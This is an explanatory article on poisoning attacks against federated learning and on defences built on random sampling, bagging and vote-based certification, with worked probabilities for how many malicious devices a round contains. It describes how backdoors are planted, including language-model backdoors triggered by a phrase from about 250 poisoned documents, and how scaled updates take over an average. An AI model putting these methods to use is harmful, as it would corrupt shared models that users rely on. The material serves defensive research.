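# Random sampling and anomaly detection against data poisoning in federated learning across many devices

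## How does federated learning across many devices work, and how can a device poison it?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that sits on many separate phones, sensors or computers, without collecting that data in one place. Each device trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting change in the model to a central server, which combines the devices' changes. Researchers at Google introduced the term in 2016. Companies now use federated learning to train models for phone keyboards and voice assistants, and some hospitals and banks use it too. Its main attraction is privacy, because what people type, say and photograph makes good training data, but few of them want it copied to a company's data centre.

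This privacy also creates a security problem, because the server cannot see the data and so cannot check whether any of it is false. Someone who controls a few devices can train on falsified records or send back a falsified change, and so damage the shared model or plant a hidden behaviour in it. One defence is random sampling, in which the system trains on a random subset of the records or devices. Another is anomaly detection, in which the server looks for contributions that differ suspiciously from the rest. How well either works depends on how many devices take part, how often the same device comes back, and how the server combines what it receives.

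### One round of federated averaging

A model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes these numbers so that the model makes fewer errors on known examples. For a keyboard that suggests the next word, one example, called a record, might be a few typed words plus the word the person typed next.

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, set out the standard procedure, federated averaging. It runs in rounds. With N devices in the population, a round goes like this:

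1. The server draws n of the N devices at random from those that are eligible at the moment. A phone usually counts as eligible only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. The server sends the current model to those n devices, along with a training program.
3. Each device trains the model on its own records, typically in several passes of gradient descent, which repeatedly shifts every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error.
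4. Each device returns its update, meaning the difference between the parameters after local training and the parameters it received.
5. The server averages the updates, adds the average to the model and begins the next round.

Write $w_t$ for the parameters at round $t$, $S_t$ for the set of n drawn devices, $\Delta_k$ for the update from device $k$ and $r_k$ for its number of records. The server then computes

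$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{r_k}{\sum_{j \in S_t} r_j}\, \Delta_k$$

where $\eta$ is a step size that the server chooses, equal to 1 in the basic version. If every device holds equally many records, the sum is just the plain average of the n updates.

Suppose a model has a single parameter, currently at 2.0, and the server draws five devices with equally many records. The devices return updates of +0.3, +0.1, +0.2, +0.4 and 0.0. The average is +0.2, so the parameter moves to 2.2. If the fourth device held 600 records and the others 100 each, its update would have 60% of the weight, and the average would be +0.3, moving the parameter to 2.3. A real keyboard model has millions of parameters, and the server does the same arithmetic for each one.

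Device sampling began as an efficiency measure, before anyone thought of it as a defence. McMahan and colleagues drew only a fraction of the devices in each round because adding more beyond a certain point brought diminishing returns.

### Billions of phones, or a few dozen organisations

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two settings for this procedure. "Cross-silo" federated learning joins 2 to 100 organisations. The server can identify each one, and they are almost always online and can take part in every round. "Cross-device" federated learning covers populations of up to ten billion phones or other small devices. A typical system draws 50 to 5,000 devices per round and runs for 500 to 10,000 rounds. At least 5% of the drawn devices drop out before they finish. The server has no lasting identifier for any device, and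 a given device will probably take part at most once, so the server cannot build up a record of which devices have behaved well.

Apple has used cross-device federated learning for its QuickType keyboard and for the classifier that recognises "Hey Siri". Google uses it for Gboard, its Android keyboard. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports that every production language model Google trains on Gboard users' data uses federated learning.

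*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent figures. To train a Japanese model on Google's older system, the server ran 3,000 rounds of 6,500 devices over 38 days. About 8.5 million different phones filled these 19.5 million places, so each participating phone had a little over two turns on average. Another 20.5 million phones were available at some point but never received a task, and 6.5 million received one but never completed it. Phones that were online often, or when few others were, were more likely to be selected. Selection was therefore only loosely random, whereas some calculations assume that every device has an equal chance.

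Daly and colleagues also describe the system that Google has built to replace this one. Phones no longer compute updates. Instead, each phone encrypts its training records and uploads them to a trusted execution environment, which is server hardware that runs only a program published in advance and keeps the operator out of its memory. The usual statement that the data never leaves the device therefore needs qualifying. But Google cannot read the records in either system, and that is what matters for poisoning.

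### Poisoned records and poisoned updates

An attacker can try to corrupt the model by tampering with a device's records or its update. In data poisoning, the attacker alters the records and lets ordinary training run on them. In model poisoning, the attacker manipulates the update directly and doesn't need to produce it from any records.

The simplest form of data poisoning is label flipping, in which the attacker changes the labels on the training data but leaves the inputs alone. With ten classes numbered 0 to 9, one common rule turns label y into 9 − y, so that every 0 becomes a 9 and every 1 an 8. An attacker can also flip a single class. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020) tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, with malicious devices that relabelled dogs as cats. When 30% of the devices were malicious, the trained model recognised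 only 19.7% of the dogs. The same share did less harm on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, where the model still recognised 58.2% of the attacked class. Recognition of the attacked class fell by about 10% when only 4% of devices were malicious, and by about 20% when 10% were. A 30% share is plausible in a small laboratory population, but in a keyboard app it would mean hundreds of millions of phones.

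Model poisoning gives an attacker more power per device than data poisoning but is harder to carry out. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) point out that data poisoning requires no access to the device's internals, whereas manipulating updates requires breaking through the operating system's security. They therefore expect an attacker to reach many more devices by data poisoning but achieve less with each. Part of the reason it achieves less is mathematical. If part of a model outputs the larger of two numbers x and y, its gradient with respect to x, which training uses to work out how far to adjust the model, is always 0 or 1, whatever the data. Falsified records can't change that, but an attacker who writes the update by hand can replace the gradient with 500.

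In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) compared manipulating updates with only poisoning records, using a next-word predictor with 80,000 participants. Eight malicious participants who manipulated their updates made the model produce the attacker's chosen word half the time. It took 400 malicious participants to achieve the same result by poisoning records alone.

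Avent and colleagues treat data poisoning as a special case of model poisoning, because poisoned records do their damage through the update they produce. A defence that held against arbitrary updates would therefore also hold against poisoned records, but the reverse is not necessarily true. In Google's newer system, phones upload records instead of computing updates, so an attacker can upload false records but has no update to manipulate.

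### Lower accuracy, or one planted behaviour

Attackers also differ in their goals. In an untargeted attack, the attacker tries to make the model worse at everything. A targeted attack changes the model's behaviour on only a few inputs. Its best-known form is the backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose.

For an image classifier, the trigger can be a small white patch. The attacker pastes it onto training pictures and labels them all "bird", so that the model later classifies any picture with the patch as a bird. For a keyboard, the trigger can be a phrase. In *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for backdoor attacks, the trigger is "pasta from Astoria tastes" and the planted next word is "delicious". That word is harmless, but an attacker could plant a brand name or a slur instead. Bagdasaryan and colleagues introduced backdoors that don't require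 changing the input. They made a classifier label cars with a racing stripe as birds, so that users' unaltered photographs would trigger the backdoor. Researchers score backdoors by the attack success rate, the share of test inputs with the trigger that the model classifies as the attacker wants.

Backdoor and untargeted attacks can overlap. Avent and colleagues note that a backdoor trigger present in every input amounts to an untargeted attack. Still, a successful backdoor barely changes accuracy on ordinary inputs, so testing the finished model on clean examples will not reveal it. Large untargeted attacks are easy to notice, but Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that small ones can go unnoticed for a long time, because an operator whose model scores 80% may have no way of knowing that it would have scored 85% without the attack.

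### Why one update can decide a plain average

In the earlier example of five devices with equally many records, an attacker who controls the fifth device can set the parameter to exactly −3. The average update must be −5, so the five updates must add up to −25. The four honest updates add up to +1.0, so the attacker sends −26.

In general, if the attacker wants the average to equal v, the update to send is

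$$\Delta_{\text{attacker}} = n\,v - \sum_{\text{honest } k} \Delta_k$$

The attacker does not need to see the honest updates. Sending $n v$, here −25, puts the parameter at −2.8, which is off by only the small amount that the honest devices contribute. A bigger round does not by itself prevent this, since an attacker facing 6,499 honest devices multiplies by 6,500 instead of 5.

*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) proved that no linear combination of updates, however the server weights them, withstands even one participant who may send anything. Weighting by record count is arguably worse, since the server cannot check that count either. Bagdasaryan and colleagues demonstrated a working attack on averaging. Their attacker trained a model that did its normal job well and also contained the backdoor, then scaled up its difference from the current shared model so that averaging would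 not dilute it. One attacker, selected in one round, brought the shared model to 100% accuracy on the backdoor task.

All of this assumes that the server accepts updates of any size and averages them unchanged. A server can instead shrink updates that are too large (norm bounding) or replace the average with a rule that a few extreme values cannot move far, such as the median (robust aggregation). The proof also assumes the worst case, in which the attacker is already in the round.

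### Why the server cannot simply clean the data

In ordinary machine learning, an engineer who suspects poisoning can open the dataset, look for mislabelled examples and delete the outliers. Avent and colleagues explain that these methods do not carry over directly to federated learning, because they require either the devices' data or other data that closely resembles it. The server has neither the inputs nor the labels, and federated learning is most useful where any clean reference set a company could assemble would be a poor substitute. People write text messages quite differently from encyclopedia articles, for example. Many systems also hide the individual updates from the server, using a cryptographic protocol called secure aggregation that reveals only their sum.

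Where the server can see individual updates, it has to judge devices by those alone, and honest updates do not look alike. For example, if one person types in English and another in German, the English speaker's next word after "die" might be "of" or "in". In German, "die" is an article, and the next word is usually a noun. Training on the English phone therefore makes "of" and "in" more likely suggestions after "die", while training on the German phone makes them less likely. The two updates change the same parameters in opposite directions, even though both people are honest and each update is correct for its own phone's records.

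Data whose distribution differs from device to device in this way is heterogeneous (papers say "non-IID", for "not independent and identically distributed"). McMahan and colleagues treat this as a defining property of federated learning, since one person's phone is never a representative sample of all users. Devices also hold different amounts of data and are available at different times. McMahan and colleagues expect speakers of American and British English to plug in their phones at different hours, so the mix of devices changes over the day. Heterogeneity makes poisoning harder to detect, because an honest phone with unusual data and a phone with flipped labels can both send updates that conflict with the majority's. If a round contains one German phone and 999 English ones, the German phone may well look like the attacker.

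### Where a defender can act

*Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) sorts defences by the stage at which they act, from the training data through the local updates to the server's coordination of the whole process. For random sampling and anomaly detection, this means making three decisions.

Choosing which records to train on can limit the influence of each falsified record. In the classic system, the device applies this choice, so it constrains an attacker who has only tampered with the data but not one who has replaced the software. The server chooses which devices take part. Drawing them at random keeps malicious devices rare in a round as long as they are rare in the population, but this fails if one attacker can pose as thousands of participants (a Sybil attack). Once the updates arrive, the server chooses which to accept. It then has to distinguish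 malicious updates from honest but unusual ones, such as those from a person who types in German when most users type in another language.

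## Does training on random samples of the records limit what poisoned records can do?

Training one model on a random sample of the records gives little protection, because the sample has on average the same share of poison as the whole. If an attacker has poisoned 100 of 50,000 records, or 0.2%, a random sample of 10,000 will contain about 20 poisoned ones, also 0.2%. Ordinary training already involves sampling, since gradient descent usually works through the records in small random batches, and models trained that way still learn backdoors.

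Sampling helps when someone trains many models on small samples and compares the results. If poisoned records are rare, most samples contain none, so the models trained on clean samples can outvote the others.

### From fitting lines to voting

Martin Fischler and Robert Bolles published an early version of this idea in 1981, called random sample consensus, or RANSAC. It fits simple models, such as a straight line, to measurements that include some large errors. An ordinary fit uses every point, so a few bad ones can pull the line away from the rest. To fit a line, RANSAC picks two points at random, draws the line through them and counts how many other points lie close to it. It repeats this many times and keeps the line with the most points nearby. If 30% of the points are wrong, both points in a random pair are good with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, so ten tries will include at least one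 good pair 99.9% of the time.

One clean sample is enough to fit a line, because counting the points near each candidate line shows which one is right. There is no check this simple for a neural network trained on a handful of records, so later methods combine the votes of many models.

In 2008 Gabriela Cretu and colleagues used voting to clean the training data of intrusion detectors, which learn what normal network traffic looks like and raise an alarm at anything else. If the recorded traffic already contains an attack, the detector learns to treat that attack as normal. Cretu's team cut the recording into short stretches of time, trained a "micro-model" on each, and removed every item that enough micro-models classified as abnormal. The stretches were consecutive rather than random, so the method worked only if an attack was confined to a few of them.

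Bagging (short for "bootstrap aggregating") trains each of many models on its own random sample of the records and predicts the label that gets the most votes. Leo Breiman introduced it in 1996 to make predictions more accurate. In 2011, Battista Biggio and colleagues proposed it as a defence against poisoning, but they did not prove how much poison it could withstand. Jia, Cao and Gong proved this in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020).

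### How many samples stay clean

Suppose an attacker has poisoned r of N records, and each model trains on k records drawn with replacement, meaning that every record goes back into the pool before the next draw. One draw misses the poison with probability 1 − r/N. The draws are independent, so the whole sample is clean with probability

$$P(\text{clean}) = \left(1 - \frac{r}{N}\right)^k$$

If r = 100 of N = 50,000 records are poisoned, each random draw has a 0.998 probability of picking a clean record. With k = 100 draws per sample, about 82% of samples contain no poisoned records, but with k = 1,000, only about 14% do. Clean samples are no longer the majority once k exceeds 346.

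Small samples therefore keep poisoned records out of most models, but they also make each model less accurate. A model trained on 100 of 50,000 records uses 0.2% of the data, which is about ten examples per class if there are ten classes of similar size. Voting recovers some of the lost accuracy because different models make different mistakes, but it can't recover patterns that hardly any of the models were trained on. If a correct but unusual pattern occurs in five of the 50,000 records, only about 1% of the models will train on it, and the other 99% will outvote them. The same mechanism suppresses poisoned records, because it suppresses rare patterns whether or not they are correct.

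In experiments by Jia and colleagues, models trained on larger samples were more accurate when there was no attack, but their accuracy fell faster as the number of poisoned records grew. By default, each model was trained on 30 images from MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits, which is three of each digit on average. For the photographs in CIFAR-10, the default was 500. The CIFAR-10 models were weak, and starting from a network that already recognised images improved them considerably, but this assumes that nobody had poisoned that network.

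### What bagging guarantees

The proof assumes the worst case, in which a single poisoned record in a model's training sample gives the attacker complete control of that model's vote.

Let $p_A$ be the share of models that vote for the winning label before the attack, and $p_B$ the share that vote for the runner-up. If the attacker alters r records, a fraction $1-(1-r/N)^k$ of the samples will contain at least one of them. At worst, all of those models switch from the winner to the runner-up. Each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so it costs the winner two votes of its lead. The prediction therefore cannot change as long as

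$$p_A - p_B > 2\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{r}{N}\right)^k\right]$$

Suppose that 75% of the models classify a picture as a dog and 15% as a cat, a lead of 60 percentage points. With N = 50,000, k = 100 and r = 100, about 18% of the samples contain poison, so the attacker can remove at most 36 points of that lead. The answer stays "dog", as it would under any attack on up to 178 records. At k = 1,000 the right-hand side is 1.73, but no lead can exceed 1, so the formula gives no guarantee even for a unanimous vote.

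Jia and colleagues proved a more general version that also covers inserted and deleted records. They showed that no stronger guarantee is possible without assumptions about how the individual models learn. There are far too many possible samples to train a model on each, so they trained about 1,000 models and estimated the vote shares from those. This leaves a small chance that the guarantee is wrong, which they set at 0.1% for the whole test set.

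The usual score for such methods is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the system provably classifies correctly whatever the attacker does within the stated limit. Using 1,000 models trained on 100 images each, Jia and colleagues certified 91.1% accuracy on MNIST against 100 poisoned images, which is only 0.17% of the dataset. On the easier task of telling ones from sevens, they certified 96.95% accuracy against 50 poisoned images, while the earlier methods they compared certified nothing.

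### Limiting how many models one record can reach

Random draws spread the records unevenly. If 1,000 models each train on 100 of 50,000 records, a record will appear in two samples on average, but about 55 records will appear in eight or more. An attacker who knew which records these were could reach far more models by poisoning them than by poisoning the same number of ordinary records.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, removed this unevenness with "hash bagging". A hash function turns a record into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same record. With 50 models, the operator divides that number by 50, and the remainder determines the single model that trains on the record. Inserting or deleting a record therefore changes only one model's sample. Altering a record can change two, because its new hash may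 move it from one sample to another. If the operator wants the samples to overlap, they can split the same records again with a second hash function, so that each record reaches one model per split.

Chen and colleagues compared this with ordinary bagging on four datasets. When the attacker could insert or delete a number of records equal to 20% of the number of models, ordinary bagging's certified accuracy was zero.

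| Dataset | Training records | Models | Records inserted or deleted | Certified accuracy, ordinary bagging | Certified accuracy, hash bagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 35,211 | 20 | 4 | 0% | 46.9% |
| Electricity prices | 35,312 | 20 | 4 | 0% | 75.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 60,000 | 50 | 10 | 0% | 83.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 10 | 0% | 51.1% |

Some of the improvement comes from calculating the effect of poisoning on all test inputs together, since the attacker has to choose one set of records for all of them. Earlier calculations treated each test input separately, as if the attacker could poison a different ten records for each one. Chen and colleagues looked for the single set that would change the most predictions, which raised the certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 47.1% to 51.1%.

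These attacks use far fewer records than the 100 that Jia and colleagues' method tolerated, mainly because there are far fewer models. If each record reaches one model, ten false records can control ten of the 50 votes, and 25 can control half. Tolerating more false records requires more models, which means smaller samples and weaker models unless the samples overlap.

### Voting over random groups of devices

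A limit on the number of poisoned records is of little use in federated learning, because an attacker who controls a device can falsify every record on it or make up the update. *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021) therefore counts malicious devices instead. The server draws many random groups of devices, trains a separate model with each group by ordinary federated averaging, and combines the models' predictions by vote.

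The proof is nearly the same. With m malicious devices among N, and groups of k devices drawn without replacement, the prediction cannot change if

$$p_A - p_B > 2\left[1 - \frac{\binom{N-m}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction on the right is the share of possible groups that contain no malicious device. If 20 of 1,000 devices are malicious and each group has ten devices, this share is about 82%.

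Grouping whole devices leaves more samples free of poison than pooling the records would, because it keeps the attacker's records together. Suppose the 1,000 devices, 20 of them malicious, hold 60 records each. A random group of ten devices trains on 600 records, and 82% of such groups contain no poison. If the server could pool all 60,000 records and draw 600 at random, fewer than one sample in 100,000 would contain no records from the malicious devices.

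Cao and colleagues trained 500 models on MNIST in this way, with 1,000 simulated devices in groups of ten. Certified accuracy was 88% with 20 malicious devices and reached zero at 61. A single shared model trained by federated averaging had no certified accuracy with even one malicious device, because that device can move a plain average to any value. Heterogeneous data lowered certified accuracy, but it was still 83% against ten malicious devices when most of each device's images came from a single digit.

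Another experiment used real smartphone motion data from 30 people to recognise activities such as walking or sitting. Thirty people form only 435 pairs, so a model could be trained for every pair, without any estimation. Certified accuracy fell to zero at nine malicious people, the point at which more than half of the pairs (225 of 435) contain at least one of them.

The MNIST experiment put each device into five groups on average, so devices did about five times the work. *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) avoided this with a second version that assigns each device to a single group by hashing its user ID. With 500 groups of about two devices each and 100 of 1,000 devices malicious, certified accuracy was 81% on evenly spread MNIST data and about 74% on heterogeneous data. The 100 malicious devices can corrupt at most 100 groups, so a label is safe if it leads by more than 200 of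 the 500 votes.

Training 500 models this way doesn't necessarily require more computation from the devices than training one. In *FLCert*, a group's model converged within about 100 rounds, whereas a single shared model needed about 1,000. If the shared model draws a tenth of the devices in each round, a device trains about 100 times either way. But the finished system has to store all 500 models and run them all for each prediction. Even with the models compressed and run in parallel, that would be a heavy load for a phone keyboard that has to suggest a word between keystrokes.

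### Why the vote does not scale easily to millions of phones

With disjoint groups, the guarantee can tolerate at most half as many malicious devices as there are groups, however many devices there are. The Japanese keyboard model described earlier trained on about 8.5 million phones. If the server divided these into 500 groups, 250 malicious phones, or 0.003% of the total, could control half of the votes in the worst case. To tolerate 1% of the phones being malicious, the server would need at least 170,000 groups of about 50 phones, with a separate model for each.

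Hashing also requires each device to have a stable identity, which phones in a typical cross-device system lack. *FLCert* relies on user IDs that can't change after registration, so a malicious device can't move to another group.

In small systems, heterogeneous data is the more pressing problem. In *CARVY-FL*, Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme case with 100 devices, each holding images of only two of the ten digits. There were five types of device, 20 of each. If the server draws five devices at random, the chance of getting one of each type is only about 4%, so most groups will have no images of some digits. Their models then vote wrongly on those digits even without an attacker.

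In CARVY-FL, each device first trains briefly and sends an update, and the server sorts the devices into types by how similar their updates are. The server then builds each group by taking one device from every type. On MNIST with 50 records per device, certified accuracy stayed above 80% with up to five malicious devices, compared with two for random grouping. It was still above 60% with nine, close to the most that a vote among 20 groups can tolerate. Grouping similar devices together gave an accuracy of only 26.7% even without an attack, because each group trained on only its own two digits.

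Unlike random grouping, this method lets a malicious device influence which group it joins by manipulating its first update. Nakada and colleagues tested this by spreading the malicious devices over as many groups as possible. With eight malicious devices, the attack success rate of a real backdoor was still about 50% lower than with random grouping. With ten or eleven, it was sometimes higher, because ten malicious devices could reach ten of the 20 groups, whereas random grouping let them reach fewer than nine on average. In the experiments, every device also took part in every round, which phones do not do.

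### The server cannot see which records a device uses

The server can draw random groups of devices itself, whereas in ordinary federated learning each device draws random samples of its own records. The server can ask a phone to train on 100 of its records chosen at random, but it sees only the resulting update. The phone might have used all its records, the same 100 every time, or none.

Record sampling can help when somebody else has slipped a few false records into an honest person's data, because an honest device will follow the instruction to sample. A spammer might do this by sending messages that end up in the training set. An attacker who controls the device can ignore the instruction, so sampling doesn't help in that case.

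In principle, a device could prove that it sampled fairly. It would first send the server a cryptographic commitment, which fixes its records without revealing them. The device and the server would then generate a random number that neither could control, and use it to choose the records for training. Finally, the device would send a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the update came from training on those records without revealing them. The commitment has to come first because a device that knew the random number in advance could arrange its records so that the poisoned ones were chosen. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* lists trusted hardware and remote attestation, in which a device gives evidence of what software it is running, as other ways to check a computation on private data.

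Existing systems mostly prove other things. *martFL* (2023), a design for a marketplace in training data, uses provably random sampling to check the server. The server publishes the new model, a random draw selects some of its parameters, and the server must prove it calculated those correctly. By the same formula as for clean samples, if the server had falsified 5% of the parameters, 100 random checks would miss all of them only 0.6% of the time. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes one system that proves the server averaged the updates correctly and another in which devices prove how well their local models perform. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) added proofs that the server followed its published rule for excluding suspicious updates. Producing and checking these proofs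 took minutes, in a setting meant for organisations rather than phones.

Even a perfect proof of sampling would show only that the device chose fairly among the records it had committed to, and those records could all be false. In Google's newer system, protected server hardware could do the sampling, which would prevent a phone from cheating on that step but not from uploading false records.

### Doing damage with true records

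An attacker who controls the sampling may not need false records. Gradient descent adjusts the model one batch at a time, and later batches partly overwrite the effect of earlier ones. Suppose a model has one parameter, which starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each record in turn. It ends at about −0.56 if the records are +1, +1, −1 and −1 in that order, and at about +0.56 if the order is reversed.

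A malicious device could use this by training on its true records in a harmful order, or by repeatedly choosing batches that favour the attacker's goal. Anyone inspecting the dataset would find nothing wrong with it. Real models are trained in much smaller steps than this one, and such effects tend to cancel out when the order is random, but random ordering protects the model only if someone other than the attacker chooses the order.

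How poisoned records are distributed among batches also affects how well the attack works. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained a language model to switch from English to German after a trigger. When they put more poisoned documents in each batch, they needed more of them in total to implant the backdoor. They suspect that success depends on the number of successive training steps that include some poison, and a batch with many poisoned documents uses them all in one step.

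### A few hundred documents can be enough

The main finding of Souly and colleagues casts doubt on diluting poison with honest data as a defence. They trained language models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The amount of training text grew in proportion to model size, so the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever it saw the trigger. They repeated every combination three times, training 72 models in all.

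A hundred poisoned documents were not enough to plant the backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text and 0.0035% of the smallest's, measured in tokens (words or parts of words). The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training text. The same was true when a finished model was fine-tuned to obey harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the attack's success.

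Collecting more honest data is therefore a poor defence against an attacker who can insert a fixed number of documents. Discarding data at random reduces that number, but only in proportion to the data discarded. If the operator trained on a random 40% of the documents, about 100 of the 250 poisoned ones would remain, which was too few for the attack to work in these experiments. But the operator would also lose 60% of the clean data, and the attacker could bring the number remaining back to about 250 by inserting 625 documents.

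The result is more encouraging for voting. The proofs above assume that one poisoned record is enough to corrupt a model, whereas these language models needed more than 100. If an operator split the data at random into ten parts and trained a model on each, 250 poisoned documents would leave about 25 in each part. On these figures, an attacker would need between 1,000 and 2,500 documents to plant the backdoor in most of the ten models. Souly and colleagues did not test this defence, and they tested only simple behaviours. Training ten large language models is also expensive. More training on clean data gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor.

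All of this training was centralised, so every poisoned document was certain to reach the model. The results don't show that a single phone could plant a backdoor in a federated model, even though one phone could easily hold 250 documents. The server averages each phone's update with thousands of others, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed 400 participants for their next-word backdoor when they poisoned only records. Unlike adding honest documents to a central dataset, adding honest phones also gives each malicious phone fewer turns to train, if the number and size of the rounds stay the same.

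## How many malicious devices end up in a randomly drawn round?

When 20% of all devices are malicious and the server draws 20 at random, a round contains four malicious devices on average. The number varies, and occasionally more than half of the drawn devices are malicious. Robust aggregation rules such as the median depend on honest updates outnumbering malicious ones, so in such a round the attacker can largely decide the result.

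### Counting the possible draws

Suppose the server draws three devices from ten, two of which are malicious. There are 120 possible groups of three. Eight of them have a malicious majority, because each must contain both malicious devices and one of the eight honest ones. If every group is equally likely, the chance of a malicious majority is 8/120, or about 6.7%.

The same counting works for any numbers. If m of N devices are malicious and the server draws n, the number X of malicious devices in the round follows the hypergeometric distribution:

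$$P(X = i) = \frac{\binom{m}{i}\binom{N-m}{n-i}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

The first factor in the numerator counts the ways to choose i malicious devices, the second counts the ways to fill the other places with honest ones, and the denominator counts all possible groups. Adding up this probability for every i above n/2 gives the chance that most devices in a round are malicious.

In a large population, taking out a few devices hardly changes the mix. Each place in the round then goes to a malicious device with probability q = m/N, almost independently of the other places, and X nearly follows the simpler binomial distribution:

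$$P(X = i) \approx \binom{n}{i} q^i (1-q)^{n-i}$$

With q = 0.2 and n = 20, the chance of exactly 11 malicious devices is 0.046%. The chance of 12 is 0.009%, and the chance of 13 or more is 0.0015%. The total chance of 11 or more is therefore about 0.06%, or one round in 1,800.

The binomial formula overstates the risk in a small population because each malicious device the server draws leaves fewer to fill the remaining places. With 30 malicious devices among 150, the exact chance is 0.018%, about a third of the binomial figure. With a million devices, the difference is negligible.

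### A small risk, repeated in every round

Training takes hundreds or thousands of rounds. If P is the chance of a malicious majority in one round and the server makes a fresh draw each time, the chance of at least one such round in T rounds is

$$1 - (1 - P)^T$$

For 20 drawn devices and 500 rounds, this comes to about 25%. For 3,000 rounds it is 82%. The number of drawn devices makes a large difference:

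| Devices drawn per round (20% malicious) | Chance of a malicious majority in one round | Chance of at least one in 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | almost 100% |
| 5 | 5.8% | almost 100% |
| 10 | 0.64% | 96% |
| 20 | 0.06% | 25% |
| 30 | 0.005% | 2.6% |
| 50 | 0.00005% | 0.02% |

Larger rounds are safer because the share of malicious devices varies less in them. Its standard deviation is $\sqrt{q(1-q)/n}$, which is about 9 percentage points for 20 devices and 0.9 points for 2,000.

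The share of malicious devices in the population matters just as much. With 20 devices per round, lowering that share from 20% to 10% makes a malicious majority about 800 times less likely, while raising it to 30% makes a malicious majority 30 times more likely.

A robust rule can also lose its guarantee before malicious devices reach a majority. An equal split between malicious and honest devices is enough to make a median fail, and including these ties raises the risk over 500 rounds from 25% to 73%. Krum, which picks the update most similar to the others, needs at least 2f + 3 updates to tolerate f malicious ones, so it can tolerate at most eight in a round of 20. A random draw exceeds that limit about 1% of the time, so at least one such round in 500 is almost certain.

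In *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, Maric and Abbas (2026) point out that breaking a rule's conditions does not always ruin the model. The damage depends on what the attacker sends and how closely the honest updates agree. An attacker free to send updates of any size can wreck the model in one round, but later honest rounds can often repair a smaller error.

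The formulas so far assume that malicious and honest devices are equally likely to take part. Maric and Abbas also work out what happens if they are not. If malicious devices are available at rate $p_B$ and honest ones at rate $p_H$, the expected malicious share among the participants is

$$\frac{m\,p_B}{m\,p_B + (N-m)\,p_H}$$

An attacker who keeps phones plugged in all day could easily make them available twice as often as other users' phones. The malicious share would then rise from 20% to 33%, and the chance of a malicious majority among 20 devices would rise from 0.06% to 3.8%. Over 500 rounds, about 19 would be expected to have a malicious majority, compared with a 25% chance of at least one such round at the original share.

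Rounds also vary in size when devices lose their connections. Maric and Abbas consider satellite networks, where a device can take part only while it is in range. They simulated 200 devices, 15% of them malicious. Each device was available 2% of the time, so an average of four took part in each round. In 21% of the rounds, at least a third of the participants were malicious. An attacker who can predict which rounds will be this small could attack only in those.

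### How many devices the server has to draw

Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, turned this arithmetic into a method for choosing the size of a round. They studied a version of federated averaging in which the server combines the updates with a robust rule instead of a plain average. Before training starts, the operator has to set how many malicious updates this rule should tolerate per round. The guarantee holds only if no round contains more malicious updates than that.

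Let α be the tolerated share, which must lie above the population's share q and below one half. A standard bound on random draws says that the malicious share of a round reaches α with probability at most $e^{-n D(\alpha, q)}$, where

$$D(\alpha, q) = \alpha \ln\frac{\alpha}{q} + (1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{1-q}$$

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probabilities are. It is zero when α equals q and grows as they separate. Over T rounds, the chance that at least one goes wrong is at most T times as large. If the operator accepts a total risk of ε, the round size must therefore satisfy

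$$n \ge \frac{1}{D(\alpha, q)} \ln\frac{T}{\varepsilon}$$

or the server must draw the whole population, if that is smaller.

The smallest sufficient round comes from setting α as close to one half as possible. Allouah and colleagues show that the condition can always be met once n reaches

$$n_{\text{th}} = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(4T/\varepsilon)}{D(1/2,\, q)} \right\rceil + 2$$

The 4 and the 2 allow for rounding, since the tolerated number of malicious devices must be a whole number below half the number drawn. For 20% malicious devices, 500 rounds and 99% confidence (ε = 0.01), D(1/2, 0.2) is 0.223 and ln(200,000) is 12.2. Dividing 12.2 by 0.223 gives 54.7, which rounds up to 55. Adding the 2 means the server has to draw 57 devices per round.

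The minimum of 57 devices is cautious because the exponential bound overstates the risk. Adding up the binomial probabilities gives a minimum of 39. The formula still shows that the minimum grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so training for 5,000 rounds instead of 500 raises it from 57 to 68. The minimum does not depend on the size of the population. Fifty-seven devices are a tiny fraction of a million phones, but a system of 25 devices would have to use all of them in every round.

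### Why larger rounds bring diminishing returns

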